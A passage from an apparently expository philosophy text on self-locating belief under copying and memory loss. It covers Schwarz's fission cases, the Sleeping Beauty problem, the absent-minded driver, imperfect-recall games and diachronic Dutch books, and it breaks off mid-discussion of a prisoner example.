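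- **Copies.** Your evidence makes it very probable that the world contains two live copies of your brain, one in a body and one in a vat, and that you are one of them.
- **Moderate Internalism.** If two people in the same world are internally alike, your evidence is compatible with your being either of them or with your being neither.
- **Self-Locating Indifference.** If your evidence is compatible with two positions in the same world, it makes them equally probable.

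Evidentialism therefore requires you to become undecided. Schwarz thinks that evidentialism is false and that you should remain confident that you are the ordinary person. He appeals to a conservative principle that learning something should not change a belief if you rationally thought beforehand that it had no bearing on that belief. On Monday you didn't think that having a duplicate on Friday would make it doubtful who you were. You may even have already known everything you would learn during the week, in which case nothing has happened that could justify a change of mind.

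An evidentialist could try to agree with him by giving up one of the assumptions. The Copies assumption is hard to deny, so suppose she drops Self-Locating Indifference and holds that the evidence always favors ordinary people over brains in vats by 100 to 1. Then on Friday your credence that you are an ordinary person should be about 0.99. But on Monday you may well have been more than 99% confident that you intended to build a brain. The conservative principle requires you to be at least as confident on Friday that you once had that intention. Since the new brain never had it, you must also be at least that confident that you are not the brain, which can be more confident than the evidentialist allows.

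Schwarz also gives a version without vats, in case the evidence rules out brains in vats altogether. In it, you build a machine that copies your whole kitchen, with you sitting at the table. In another version, aliens duplicate the Earth in a distant part of the universe, and ten years later they turn the inhabitants of the original Earth into brains in vats. You know all this and keep track of the time. The conservative principle implies that after ten years you should be confident that you are a brain in a vat, so a bias against vats would only make the conflict worse.

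That leaves Moderate Internalism. Some philosophers think that an ordinary person's evidence rules out her being a brain in a vat, even if she and such a brain are internally alike. But the two people in the two kitchens can be alike in everything but their histories. For your evidence to favor your being the original, it would have to include facts about your past that nothing in your present condition reveals. Schwarz allows that someone could hold this view, but he devised the case of the three chests to argue against it.

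Schwarz has other reasons for staying confident, including some about bets and having yourself copied on purpose, and one about accuracy. If you become undecided about whether you are the original, your Brier loss on that question goes from about 0 to 1/4, and you could have foreseen this on Monday. The evidentialist can reply that the duplicate's accuracy matters too. If you and the duplicate are both certain of being the original, your loss is 0 and the duplicate's is 1. If you are both undecided, you each have a loss of 1/4. So equal credences minimize the total loss, although certainty minimizes yours.

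Schwarz leaves the duplicate out on the grounds that dynamic norms govern how one belief state develops from another, and that the brain's beliefs did not develop from yours. But whether they did depends on how you made the brain. He concedes in a note that it is not obvious why a brain copied from yours shouldn't count as one of your continuations. To avoid the problem, he suggests copying the brain of somebody else, Pedro, and changing the copies at random until one happens to match yours.

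This works for Vat, but it makes the original cases less clear. Schwarz also thinks Dr. Evil should remain confident that he is Dr. Evil. But if the Force made Dup by scanning Dr. Evil, Dup's beliefs come from Dr. Evil's, which makes it harder to treat Dup as an outsider whose mistakes don't count.

### Ninety-nine copies

Schwarz's other main case, Fission Gamble, avoids this difficulty, because there everyone with your memories counts as your continuation.

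You and your friend Pedro go to sleep in a building with 100 identical-looking rooms. The experimenter tosses a coin with a 99% chance of landing heads. If it lands heads, he moves you to a random room and puts Pedro through a machine that splits him into 99 copies, one for each of the other rooms. If it lands tails, he moves Pedro to a random room and splits you into 99 copies instead. Everyone then wakes up. You know all this in advance. When you wake, how confident should you be that the coin landed heads?

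An evidentialist can reason as follows. You are in one of 100 rooms, and until you consider who you are, you have no reason to favor any of them. If the coin landed heads, only one room holds someone with your memories. If it landed tails, 99 do. You notice that you have your memories and not Pedro's.

| Coin | Chance | Share of rooms holding someone with your memories | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
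| Heads | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |
| Tails | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |

The two products are equal, so your credence in heads should be 0.5.

Schwarz thinks your credence should stay at 0.99, where it was when you fell asleep, because nothing you have learned since bears on the toss. If you already knew what the rooms looked like, you may not have learned anything unexpected. You also knew before you woke up that you are not Pedro.

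The calculation treats all 100 rooms alike. You could get back to 0.99 by giving half your credence to being the one person who was not split, and dividing the other half among the 99 who were. Someone with your memories would then be equally likely after heads and after tails, and you would learn nothing about the coin from noticing that you are not Pedro. Schwarz mentions this option but can't see what would justify it.

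Counting genuine memories as evidence doesn't help here. Suppose that splitting ends a person's existence, and that nobody can genuinely remember a time before they existed. If you genuinely remember going to sleep, your evidence would then imply that the coin landed heads, so your credence in heads should be 1, which also seems wrong.

Accuracy does not settle what you should believe, because the answer depends on how you count the people who inherit your beliefs. One person inherits them after heads, and 99 do after tails. The table compares the expected Brier loss of two policies, calculated before the toss.

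| Credence in heads on waking | Expected loss, averaging over your continuations | Expected loss, adding up over your continuations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

If you average accuracy across the people who exist after the copying, you should stay at 0.99, and if you add it up, you should move to 0.5. Schwarz says moving to 0.5 reduces expected accuracy, but that is true only if you average. Adding has its own drawback, since it gives a very unlikely result as much weight as a nearly certain one merely because more people would exist to be wrong about it.

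### Does it matter who survives?

Many people doubt that you could survive being split into 99 copies. If they are right, you might think that waking up shows that the coin landed heads. Schwarz replies that the same reasoning would let you refute the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics just by noticing that you still exist. On that interpretation, every possible outcome of a measurement occurs on some branch of the universe, and people constantly split along with it.

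*Belief update across fission* (Schwarz, 2015) argues that what you should believe after being copied doesn't depend on whether you survive. Fred lives on a planet called Sunday, which has two moons, Monday and Tuesday. While he sleeps, a machine scans his body, destroys it and sends a signal to both moons, where other machines rebuild him from local matter. Philosophers disagree about what has happened to Fred, and Jones and Müller describe three of their views. Derek Parfit thought there may be no answer to which of the two is Fred. David Lewis thought that two people had shared a body all along. Theodore Sider thinks that a person is strictly only a momentary stage, which in this case has two later counterparts.

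Whichever of them is right, two people wake up with beliefs that came from Fred's, and we can ask what they should believe. Schwarz suggests imagining that you are designing intelligent amoebae that regularly divide. You would have to decide how their beliefs should change when they divide, and you could do so without knowing whether an amoeba survives its own division.

Schwarz's rule has two steps. First, you move your credence in each possibility to the one that follows it, dividing the credence if several follow. Then you conditionalize on what you learn. If Fred knows the plan, each person who wakes should start with a credence of 1/2 that he is on Monday. A follower of Lewis might say that, before he went to sleep, Fred was already unsure which of two people he was. Schwarz shows that this model gives the same credences on waking.

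He also considers a version in which somebody tosses a fair coin and cuts the signal to Tuesday if the coin lands heads. The rule then gives a credence of 1/2 to heads, 1/4 to tails and being on Monday, and 1/4 to tails and being on Tuesday. Somebody who finds out that he is on Monday should raise his credence in heads to 2/3.

This conflicts with the chain of duplication cases, which would give heads 1/3. To see where the two disagree, suppose that the machines always send both signals and that, if the coin landed heads, anyone on Tuesday is told so an hour after waking. Schwarz's rule gives each of the four possibilities a starting credence of 1/4, so a person who hears nothing ends up with 1/3 in heads. This matches the first case in the chain. The rule gives a different answer when the extra person never exists, because nobody assigned any credence to being that person and there is nothing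 to rule out. The seemingly harmless point about the order of evidence therefore also relies on the assumption that ruling someone out is the same as never having had to consider him.

The Everett interpretation gives some reason to prefer the rule. Suppose a physicist has a credence of 1/2 in it and makes a measurement with two possible outcomes. If she reasoned as in the chain, two continuations would count for twice as much as one, and her credence would rise to 2/3 before she looked at the result. After another measurement it would be 4/5. Schwarz raises this problem for a different family of rules, under which you first update your beliefs about the world and then work out where you are in it. Under his own rule, the physicist's credence stays at 1/2.

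Schwarz's rule doesn't always require equal shares. He suggests that if one continuation is in a skeptical scenario, such as a vat, it should perhaps get less of the credence. In the case of Dr. Evil and Dup, a duplicate scanned from him, this could justify answers anywhere between 1/2 and near certainty, depending on how far Dup counts as a continuation of Dr. Evil. Schwarz admits that it is hard to say where to draw the line.

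### What copying adds to the impossibility argument

The impossibility argument depends on a case where an agent cannot keep what she has learned, and copying doesn't provide one. In Vat and Fission Gamble, you can stay as confident as you were if you have an ordinary disposition to keep your beliefs until you learn something relevant. You don't need a strange disposition like the one that protects a belief about the red chest from the midnight reset. You can therefore meet the requirement even on the architectural reading.

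The duplicate brain in the vat will have the same disposition and will be wrong about almost everything in its past. But it did not exist on Monday, so it has not lost any knowledge, unlike the mistaken traveler in Shangri-La, who once knew which road he was on.

Schwarz and Elga disagree about whether rationality requires you to keep your confidence after you have been copied. If Schwarz is right, it does, and you can comply. If Elga is right, the first premise of the impossibility argument is false. A perfectly rational Al would stop being certain that he is Al, even though he knew the whole plan when he went to bed and wakes with his memory intact and no new evidence that he is someone else. Al can meet that requirement too, so copying doesn't make perfect rationality impossible on either view.

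A defender of the first premise might try to accept Elga's verdict by limiting the premise to beliefs about what the world is like, but Fission Gamble makes this hard to defend. We already give up self-locating beliefs without being irrational, as when Monday turns into Tuesday, and perhaps Al's belief about who he is could be another exception. In Fission Gamble, however, the belief is about how a coin landed, which is a fact about the world. If credences should match present evidence, your credence about the coin falls from 0.99 to 0.5 overnight, although you have forgotten nothing.

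## What should an agent believe and do when it cannot tell a first occasion from a repeat?

A memory reset can leave one person with the same memories at two different times, much as duplication leaves two bodies with the same memories. She then can't tell whether something is happening for the first time. The standard example is the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Elga brought to philosophers' attention in 2000.

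On Sunday, experimenters explain their plan to Beauty. They will put her to sleep, toss a fair coin, and wake her on Monday however it lands. If it lands heads, she will then sleep through Tuesday. If it lands tails, they will erase her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday, in exactly the same state as on Monday. When she wakes up on Monday, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

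### A third or a half

Beauty has three possibilities to consider: heads and Monday, tails and Monday, and tails and Tuesday. Elga argues that she should give them equal credence. If she learned that it was Monday, she should think heads and tails equally likely, so the two Monday possibilities deserve the same credence. If she learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to favor either day, so the two tails possibilities deserve the same credence too. Each possibility therefore gets 1/3, and because only one of them includes heads, her credence in heads should also be 1/3. This matches the long-run frequency, since about a third of wakings in repeated experiments would follow heads.

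Halpern (2018) gives an extreme case in *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered*. Suppose the coin has a 99% chance of landing heads, and the experimenters wake Beauty once after heads but 9,900 times after tails. By Elga's reasoning, she should wake up 99% confident of tails, although she fell asleep almost certain of heads and has experienced nothing she didn't expect.

David Lewis argued in 2001 that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2 when she wakes. It was 1/2 on Sunday, and she knew then that she would wake up, so waking gives her no new evidence about the coin. Her credences are then 1/2 for heads and Monday and 1/4 for each tails possibility. If she learns that it is Monday, her credence in heads rises to (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3. This is awkward because the experimenters don't need the result until Monday night. If they put off the toss until then, Lewis's Beauty would be 2/3 confident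 that a fair coin nobody has tossed yet will land heads.

Philosophers who answer 1/3 are called thirders, and those who answer 1/2 are called halfers. Double halfers avoid Lewis's result by keeping Beauty's credence at 1/2 after she learns that it is Monday, so they can't treat that information as ordinary evidence.

Halpern thinks Elga infers too quickly from what Beauty should believe on learning that it is Monday to what she should believe on the supposition that it is. The two can differ. For example, a husband might think his wife so clever that, on the supposition that she is unfaithful, he is very unlikely to find out. But if he learned that she was unfaithful, he would be certain that he had found out. So a halfer can agree that Beauty should be undecided about the coin if someone tells her the day, and still deny that this determines what she should believe if nobody tells her.

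### Slow drugs and lucid dreams

Cian Dorr supports a credence of 1/3 in heads by comparing the problem with a clearer one. The experimenters wake Beauty on both days however the coin lands, but after heads they use a weaker drug, so her memories of Monday return a minute after she wakes on Tuesday. When she first wakes, she should give a credence of 1/4 to each of the four combinations of coin result and day. If a minute passes and no memories return, she can rule out the combination of heads and Tuesday, and her credence in heads falls to 1/3. Arntzenius argues similarly, and both assume, as in the duplication cases, that the order in which she gets her evidence doesn't matter.

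Some halfers object that the original Beauty never gets the chance to find out that it is Tuesday after heads, because she is asleep then. Ackermans answers this by giving her lucid dreams, in which she knows she is dreaming. She has one early each morning, before the experimenters either wake her or let her sleep on. The dream tells her nothing about the coin, so her credence in heads is 1/2 while it lasts. She also doesn't know which day it is. Let x be her credence, while dreaming, in heads and Monday. When the experimenters wake her, she rules out heads and Tuesday, and her credence in heads becomes:

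x / (x + 1/2)

This is less than 1/2 whenever x is less than 1/2, and x must be less than 1/2 if she gave any credence to heads and Tuesday. If she thought the two days equally likely, x is 1/4 and the answer is 1/3.

To keep her credence in heads at 1/2, Beauty would have to move all her credence in heads and Tuesday to heads and Monday. Ackermans shows the problem with this through an example. Suppose you have lost track of the date and give equal credence to each day in June. Someone tosses a coin and will kill you in five seconds if it landed heads, unless today is June 1. You survive. By conditionalization, your credence in heads should drop to 1/31. If you instead moved your credence as the halfer needs Beauty to, your credence in heads would stay at 1/2, and you would be certain that if the coin landed heads, today is June 1.

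The dreaming argument works only if the experimenters also erase Beauty's memory after heads. Otherwise, if she dreamed on Tuesday after heads, she would remember waking on Monday and could tell which day it was. Elga and Lewis both included this erasure in their descriptions of the experiment, but many later philosophers left it out, and nobody seems to have thought it mattered.

### Has Beauty forgotten anything?

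When Beauty wakes on Monday, she remembers Sunday perfectly. None of her memories have been erased yet, and if the coin lands heads, none ever will be. So if she is less than perfectly rational that morning, past memory loss isn't the cause.

Halpern goes further and argues that forgetting is not the real source of the problem. He describes an agent as passing through a series of internal states, each containing all the information she can access at that moment. She has perfect recall if her current state always determines the series of states she has been through, ignoring immediate repetitions so that an agent who can't feel time passing may still qualify. Whether Beauty has perfect recall then depends on how much of her story the model includes.

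| What the model includes | Her series of states on Monday | Her series on Tuesday | Perfect recall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the times when she is awake | Before, awake | Before, awake | Yes |
| Her periods of sleep as well | Before, asleep, awake | Before, asleep, awake, asleep, awake | No |
| A chance that someone tells her it is Monday | Before, awake | Before, told it is Monday, awake | No |

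The model in the top row also fits a story without any drug. Suppose a woman forgets nothing but is unaware of time passing. Someone tells her that the experiment is over after one round if a coin lands heads, and after two rounds if it lands tails. Whenever she asks herself during the experiment how the coin landed, she faces the same three possibilities as Beauty. Halpern concludes that Beauty's real difficulty is "asynchrony", meaning that she doesn't know what time it is.

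Schwarz, in *Sleeping Beauty as losing track of time*, disagrees and thinks that the possible memory loss on Monday night makes the problem hard. Halpern's alternative story shows that someone can lose track of time without forgetting, but in the original story, the possible memory loss keeps Beauty from knowing the day. If she could count on remembering Monday's waking, she would recognize Tuesday when it came.

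### Conditionalizing without a clock

An example about a prisoner, which Arntzenius credits to John Collins, separates the two problems. The prisoner has two clocks that run at the right speed, but clock A starts at 6 p.m. and clock B at 7 p.m. He knows that one of them is right and gives each a probability of 1/2. He also knows that the jailer has tossed a fair coin and will turn off the lights at midnight if it landed heads.

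Suppose clock A is right and it is now 11:30. Clock B reads 12:30, and the light is on. If B were right and the coin had landed heads, the cell would be dark. That leaves three of the four combinations of accurate clock and coin result, and B is right in only one of them, so the prisoner's credence that B is right should be 1/3. Now suppose B is right instead. At 11:30 clock A reads 10:30, and the light would still be on whichever clock was right, so his credence that B is right should be 1/2.

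This seems to break Reflection. At the start of the evening, the prisoner can work out that his credence in B will be 1/3 at 11:30 only if B is wrong. So if he supposes that he will have that credence, he should give B a credence of 0, even though he will have lost no memories by 11:30.

Halpern replies that the prisoner can trust any later belief if he will know when he has it, but that he won't know when it is 11:30. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane made essentially the same point in a 2004 response to Arntzenius. They also stressed that the usual results about conditionalization assume that an agent's information at each time refines her earlier information.

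The prisoner can avoid the trouble by planning for a moment that he will recognize, such as when clock A says 11:30 and clock B says 12:30. The light will then be on with probability 3/4 and off with probability 1/4. If it is on, his credence in heads should be 1/3. If it is off, he should be certain of heads. The weighted average is 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 1/2, which is his credence at the start.

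Beauty can reason in the same way about whole histories instead of particular days. Waking rules out neither the heads history nor the tails history, so conditionalizing leaves her credence in heads at 1/2. Halpern proves that this works for any agent with perfect recall who divides the probability of a history among the moments in it that she can't tell apart. Elga's method gives every such moment the full probability of its history and then rescales the results. If the coin's chance of landing heads is b, Halpern's method gives Beauty a credence of b in heads. Elga's gives b/(2 − b), which is 1/3 for a fair coin, so her credence changes although she has ruled out no history.

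Milano's *Bayesian Beauty*, however, sets up the Sleeping Beauty problem in a standard Bayesian framework in which the answer 1/3 satisfies the usual principles of rationality. Whether Beauty can count as conditionalizing depends partly on what she may conditionalize on.

### Which answer belongs to an ideal agent?

Schwarz distinguishes what Beauty would believe if she could always follow the ideal rule from what she should believe given that she may be unable to follow it. He first adjusts conditionalization for the passage of time, so that your new credence in a claim should be your old credence that it would be true after the update, given the evidence you would then have. On Sunday, Beauty is sure that it will be Monday when she next wakes up, and she gives heads a credence of 1/2. If she follows the rule, she will wake on Monday certain of the day and still giving heads a credence of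 1/2. Schwarz calls this "steadfast halfing".

She can be certain on Monday that it is Monday. But after tails, the reset will leave her just as certain on Tuesday that it is Monday. In a simpler version without a coin, she knows that a reset will happen. If she were certain on both mornings that it was Monday, her Brier loss would be 0 on Monday and 2 on Tuesday, for a total of 2. If she gave each day a credence of 1/2, her loss would be 1/2 each morning, for a total of 1. She can't know the day on both mornings, so Schwarz thinks she should be undecided on both.

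The answer for the coin depends on which mornings are counted and how much weight each gets. The table gives Beauty's credences in heads-Monday, tails-Monday and tails-Tuesday, in that order, followed by her expected Brier loss, calculated on Sunday.

| Credences | Expected loss, Monday only | Expected loss, averaging the mornings after tails | Expected loss, adding them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/2, 0 (steadfast) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
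| 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 (Lewis) | 0.63 | 0.63 | 1.06 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 (Elga) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

Each answer does best in one column. Schwarz rejects the Monday-only column because Beauty's choice on Sunday also fixes her beliefs on Tuesday. He prefers averaging to adding, partly because of the problem about the Everett interpretation. He also points out that if you add up accuracy, and even inaccurate beliefs score above zero, you can raise the total just by splitting into many people with inaccurate beliefs. If every score is negative, as when you count losses, staying one person with inaccurate beliefs scores better than becoming many people with accurate ones.

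Lewis's credences are therefore those of an agent who may be unable to keep track of what day it is. Schwarz holds that they apply even if the coin lands heads and nobody tampers with her memory, because rational requirements don't depend on how an unseen coin landed.

Schwarz agrees with thirders that Beauty's present evidence supports heads to degree 1/3. Her knowledge of the setup supports all four combinations of coin and day equally, and being awake rules out one of them. An evidentialist should therefore be a thirder. Schwarz is not an evidentialist, and he suspects that much of the disagreement about Beauty is really about whether past beliefs constrain present ones.

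However, averaging makes the answer depend, oddly, on whether Beauty still remembers Monday when she wakes up on Wednesday, and Ackermans uses this against him. The average covers every later state that her choice on Sunday directly produces. If she remembers Monday, her beliefs on Wednesday come from later updates, so Wednesday is left out. If the experimenters have erased Monday, her beliefs on Wednesday come straight from Sunday, so Wednesday is included.

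| When the experimenters erase her memory | Credence in heads on Monday |
|---|---|
| On Monday night, only after tails | 1/2 |
| On Monday night, however the coin lands | 1/3 |
| After every waking | 3/7 |

What Beauty will remember on Wednesday seems irrelevant to her opinion about the coin on Monday. Ackermans gives a more extreme case, with a million wakings after tails, each after a memory reset. Beauty immediately learns the day on all of them except Monday and Tuesday. Averaging then makes her 99.9998% confident of heads on Monday. Averaging only over mornings she can't tell apart repairs the rule and restores 1/2 in all these versions. But the repaired rule gives a different answer if she has lucid dreams, so her view of the coin still depends on something that seems irrelevant.

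These objections affect the number that Schwarz recommends more than his distinction between the ideal rule and its replacement. His account gives two answers to whether Beauty is perfectly rational on Monday. If perfect rationality means making the ideal update from Sunday to Monday, she can manage it. If it means having a disposition that would also keep her beliefs accurate through Tuesday, which is closer to the architectural reading, the reset prevents it. The second answer depends on the drug being thorough. In a note, Schwarz says that if the drug only made the two mornings hard to tell apart, and some difference in her internal state allowed her to believe on Tuesday that it was Tuesday, she should believe it.

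### From beliefs to choices

Beauty's bets needn't reveal what she believes. Halpern imagines paying her $1 for every correct guess about the coin. If she always says "tails", she can expect $1, because she guesses correctly twice if the coin lands tails, whereas if she always says "heads", she can expect only 50 cents. She should therefore say "tails" even if her credence in tails is only 1/2. If the experimenters instead pay her once per experiment, she has no reason to prefer either guess.

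Beauty also has to consider how her present choice relates to her choice on the other day. In *The Wednesday Sleeping Beauty Problem*, Schwarz discusses what she should believe about the coin after the experiment, a question Kenny Easwaran once asked him. Suppose Beauty has Lewis's credences and is about to go back to sleep. If it is Monday and the coin landed tails, a reset will undo whatever she now plans to believe. It seems she can ignore this possibility, in which case her credence in heads would be 2/3 on Wednesday.

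Schwarz thinks the answer is probably 1/2. Sleeping Beauty can be confident that, if the coin landed tails, she makes the same plan on Tuesday as on Monday, and Tuesday's plan takes effect. So whatever credence she now plans to have is the one she will have on Wednesday, and the coin is equally likely to have landed either way. This reasoning uses evidential decision theory, which evaluates a choice by what you should expect if you make it, including what it tells you about your other choices. Causal decision theory counts only a choice's effects. Schwarz expects it to give 1/2 as well, but says he isn't sure how to show this directly.

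### The absent-minded driver

A case that Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published in 1997 shows how much this can matter. A driver is on a road with two exits that look the same. If he leaves at the first exit, he gets nothing. If he leaves at the second, he gets 4, and if he drives past both, he gets 1. He knows all this, but he also knows that when he reaches an exit, he won't remember whether he has already passed one.

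If he plans to leave whenever he sees an exit, he gets 0. If he plans always to drive on, he gets 1. He can do better by leaving it to chance. If he drives on at each junction with probability p, he leaves at the second exit with probability p(1 − p) and passes both with probability p². The plan is worth:

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

The best value of p is 2/3, which makes the plan worth 8/3 − 4/3 = 4/3.

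Now suppose he has adopted this plan and comes to a junction. He was certain to reach the first junction and had a 2/3 chance of reaching the second, so a thirder would assign credence 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5 to being at the first. He wonders whether to stick to the plan or drive on with some other probability, q.

Suppose he assumes that his new choice will apply at both junctions. If he is at the first, it is worth 4q − 3q². If he is at the second, it is worth 4(1 − q) + q = 4 − 3q. Together, these give:

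3/5 (4q − 3q²) + 2/5 (4 − 3q) = 8/5 + 6q/5 − 9q²/5

This is highest when q is 1/3, at 9/5, compared with 8/5 if he keeps to the plan. So he wants to change his mind, although he has learned nothing he didn't expect when he set out. Changing would be a mistake, because driving on with probability 1/3 at every junction gives an average of 4/3 − 1/3 = 1, less than the plan's 4/3.

Suppose he assumes instead that his new choice applies only at the present junction and that he follows the original plan at the other. If he is at the first junction, driving on takes him to the second, where the plan is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2. His choice is then worth:

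3/5 × 2q + 2/5 (4 − 3q) = 8/5

The terms with q cancel, so every choice is equally good, and he has no reason to depart from the plan.

The driver who wanted to change his mind had counted the effects of his choice twice. The thirder's credence of 3/5 counts a trip past both junctions as two moments, one at each junction. At each moment, the driver also credited his choice with its effects at both junctions. If he chooses again only for the present junction, he counts each effect once.

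Replacing the thirder's credence with a halfer's doesn't fix the mistake by itself. If the driver splits the probability of each trip among the junctions on it, his credence that he is at the first is 2/3. If he keeps that credence fixed and re-chooses q for both junctions, he prefers q = 5/12. To avoid the mistake, he also has to recalculate the probabilities of the trips for each q he considers. Every trip includes at least one junction, so seeing a junction rules out no trip, and the expected payoff of choosing q for both is still 4q − 3q², as it was before he set out. He then prefers q = 2/3 again.

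### Matching beliefs to decisions

In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023), Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues study these pairings for any game in which a single player may forget what it knew or did earlier. They have artificial agents in mind, such as a driving assistant that isn't allowed to store information about its human driver. They group decision points that the player can't tell apart, such as the absent-minded driver's two junctions, into an "information set".

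A player who combines a general version of thirding with causal decision theory considers changing its choice only at the present decision point. A player who combines a general version of double halving with evidential decision theory considers changing its choice at every point in the same information set. A plan is an equilibrium for a player who never wants to make the kind of change it considers. The best plan available before the game is always an equilibrium for both kinds of player, so thirders and double halfers can both follow it without regret, as long as thirders use causal decision theory and double halfers use evidential decision theory.

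The reverse doesn't hold, because an agent can be content with a plan that is not the best. You can check this with a small game that Tewolde and colleagues use as an example. The player chooses L, C or R at one information set and X or Y at another. If each letter stands for the probability of that action, the expected payoff is 5LRX + RY. The best plan is to choose L and R half the time each, and always X, and its expected payoff is 5/4.

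Suppose the player instead plans always to choose R and Y, which is worth 1. If she reconsiders only her choice of R, she has no reason to change it, because with Y fixed, R already gives the highest payoff. If she reconsiders only Y, she has no reason to switch to X, which would yield nothing because she never chooses L. Both kinds of player would therefore stick with this plan. To reach the better plan, she would have to change both choices together, which she never considers.

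Finding the best plan can also be very hard. When a single player forgets nothing, a known method finds it in a reasonable time, even for large games. Tewolde and colleagues show that once the player can forget, even deciding whether some plan is worth at least a given amount is "NP-hard", which means at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. This holds even for games with only one information set and no more than three moves. They also show that no general method can quickly get as close as you like to the best value, unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false.

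The difficulty arises because the value of a plan is a polynomial in the probabilities it assigns, like the driver's 4p − 3p². With more actions and more information sets, such a polynomial can have many peaks, and a player who reaches one may not know that another is higher. The causal equilibria are exactly the plans that no small change improves, to a first approximation, so a player can look for one by improving a plan gradually. Even so, finding one precisely is as hard as any problem in the class Continuous Local Search. Finding an evidential equilibrium is NP-hard.

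Real agents might know that they are forgetful and want to plan around it, but have no practical way to find the plan that would serve them best. An ideally rational agent would not have this problem, because it has no computational limits.

### Can a good plan replace perfect belief?

A good plan can help a lot in deciding what to do. The driver can drive on two times out of three without knowing which junction he is at, or even having an opinion about it. But his forgetfulness still lowers his payoff. If he could remember passing an exit, he would always leave at the second and get 4 instead of an average of 4/3.

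Acting well does not show that an agent's beliefs are reasonable. In *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule*, Conitzer (2015) argues that this rule, a general version of double halving, can prescribe credences that nobody could reasonably hold and that violate Reflection. Suppose experimenters toss two fair coins. They wake Beauty on Monday to show her one coin and on Tuesday to show her the other, each time with no memory of any other waking. If she sees heads, then under the Halfer Rule she learns about the coins only that at least one landed heads. Three combinations remain, and the coins match in one of them, so her credence that they match should be 1/3. The same reasoning gives 1/3 if she sees tails. She therefore knows on Sunday that her credence will drop from 1/2 to 1/3 whatever she sees.

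Her bets can still be sensible, because her method of decision can make up for her strange credence. Suppose that whenever she sees heads, she can bet $1 at even odds that the coins match. Her credence of 1/3 would make a single bet a bad one, but if she uses evidential decision theory, she reasons that she will bet twice if both coins landed heads and once if only one did. Her expected gain is then 1/3 × $2 − 2/3 × $1 = $0, so she regards the bet as fair, as she would if she had thought all along that the coins were equally likely to match or not.

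Plans that aim at accurate beliefs instead of money have their own problem. Schwarz gives an example in which you will lose all your geographical knowledge tonight unless you become confident that the moon is made of cheese. A plan that minimized your total inaccuracy might well require you to believe it. Schwarz treats such "epistemic bribes" as an unsolved difficulty for evaluating a belief by its effects on all your later beliefs. It seems clear that a person who accepted the bribe would benefit from it, but the belief they acquired would be irrational.

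So an agent can have the best plan available and still lack the beliefs that perfect rationality would require. How much this supports the impossibility argument depends on what causes the problem. The driver's trouble comes from his own poor memory, the kind of limit an ideal agent isn't supposed to have, whereas Beauty's comes from the experimenters. After heads, they never interfere with her, and if she is unsure on Monday what day it is, it is only because she has taken their plan into account.

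## Do sure losses from foreseen belief changes show irrationality?

Suppose you are 80% confident that it will rain on Saturday, and you know that by tomorrow your confidence will have dropped to 50%, whatever you learn in the meantime. Today a bookie offers you a ticket that pays $100 if it rains on Saturday. You buy it for $80, which seems fair to you. Tomorrow he offers to buy it back for $50, which will seem just as fair. If you make both trades, you lose $30 whether or not it rains.

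The two trades form a Dutch book because you find each bet acceptable when the bookie offers it, but together they guarantee a loss. The book is diachronic because he offers the bets at different times. Isaac Levi and Patrick Maher objected that you would foresee the loss and decline the first bet. But declining may not help, because even if you never bought the ticket, the bookie can offer you $50 tomorrow for a promise to pay $100 if it rains. By your present credence, you expect to lose $30 on that deal.

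People who lose information in foreseeable ways are easy to exploit with Dutch books, which guarantee a loss. If a guaranteed loss is a sign of irrationality, Dutch books would support the impossibility argument's first premise.

### From test results to future beliefs

David Lewis devised a diachronic Dutch book against people who don't conditionalize, and Paul Teller published it in 1973. Before her test, Ruth's credence in a positive result is 0.27, and her credence that she is infected, given a positive result, is one third. Suppose she plans to raise her credence in infection to 0.6 if the result is positive.

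Before the test, the bookie buys a ticket from her for $100 that pays $300 if she is infected. The sale is cancelled if the result is negative. He also offers her a side bet that wins her $58.40 if the result is positive and costs her $21.60 if it is negative. Both deals are fair by her credences. If the result is positive, he sells her an identical ticket for $180, which is by then a fair price.

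| | Positive result | Negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Selling the ticket and buying it back | −$80.00 | $0 |
| Side bet | +$58.40 | −$21.60 |
| Total | −$21.60 | −$21.60 |

If she planned to conditionalize, she would pay only $100 for the second ticket, and the bookie would make nothing. Brian Skyrms later proved that nobody can construct such a book against an agent who conditionalizes and whose credences obey the laws of probability.

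In 1984, van Fraassen used the same construction to defend Reflection. He replaced the test result with a fact about your future, such as "tomorrow my credence in rain will be 0.5". If your credence in rain on that supposition is not 0.5, a bookie can guarantee himself a profit with the same three bets. Van Fraassen concluded that rationality requires Reflection as well as conditionalization.

### A drug that makes you think you can fly

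David Christensen replied in 1991 with the example of a drug called LSQ, which makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. If you know that you are about to take it, Reflection requires you to be 99% confident now that you can fly, which is plainly bad advice. But if you ignore Reflection, a bookie can pay you $1 today for a ticket that pays $100 if you can fly, then sell it back to you for $99 after the drug takes effect.

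Foreseen forgetting causes the same problem, as with the spaghetti dinner, and so does foreseen gullibility. Briggs discusses an example of Maher's in which your friend Persi, a magician, is about to tell you how a fair coin landed. You are 90% confident that he knows and think that otherwise he will guess, but he is so persuasive that you will end up certain he is right. Reflection requires you to be certain of heads on the supposition that he will convince you of it. Your credence on that supposition should be only 0.95, because there is a 10% chance that he is guessing and half of his guesses are wrong.

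Christensen concluded that diachronic Dutch books don't reveal irrationality. In his view, having one belief today and a conflicting one tomorrow is no worse than two people disagreeing. Briggs objects that we need some agreement between our earlier and later selves to reason and plan. By 1995, van Fraassen was defending Reflection with an argument that did not rely on Dutch books.

### A prisoner who forgets nothing

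Restricting Reflection to people who expect no drugs, tricks or memory loss isn't enough to save it. John Collins shows this with the example of a prisoner who has two clocks and a light that goes off at midnight if a fair coin landed heads.

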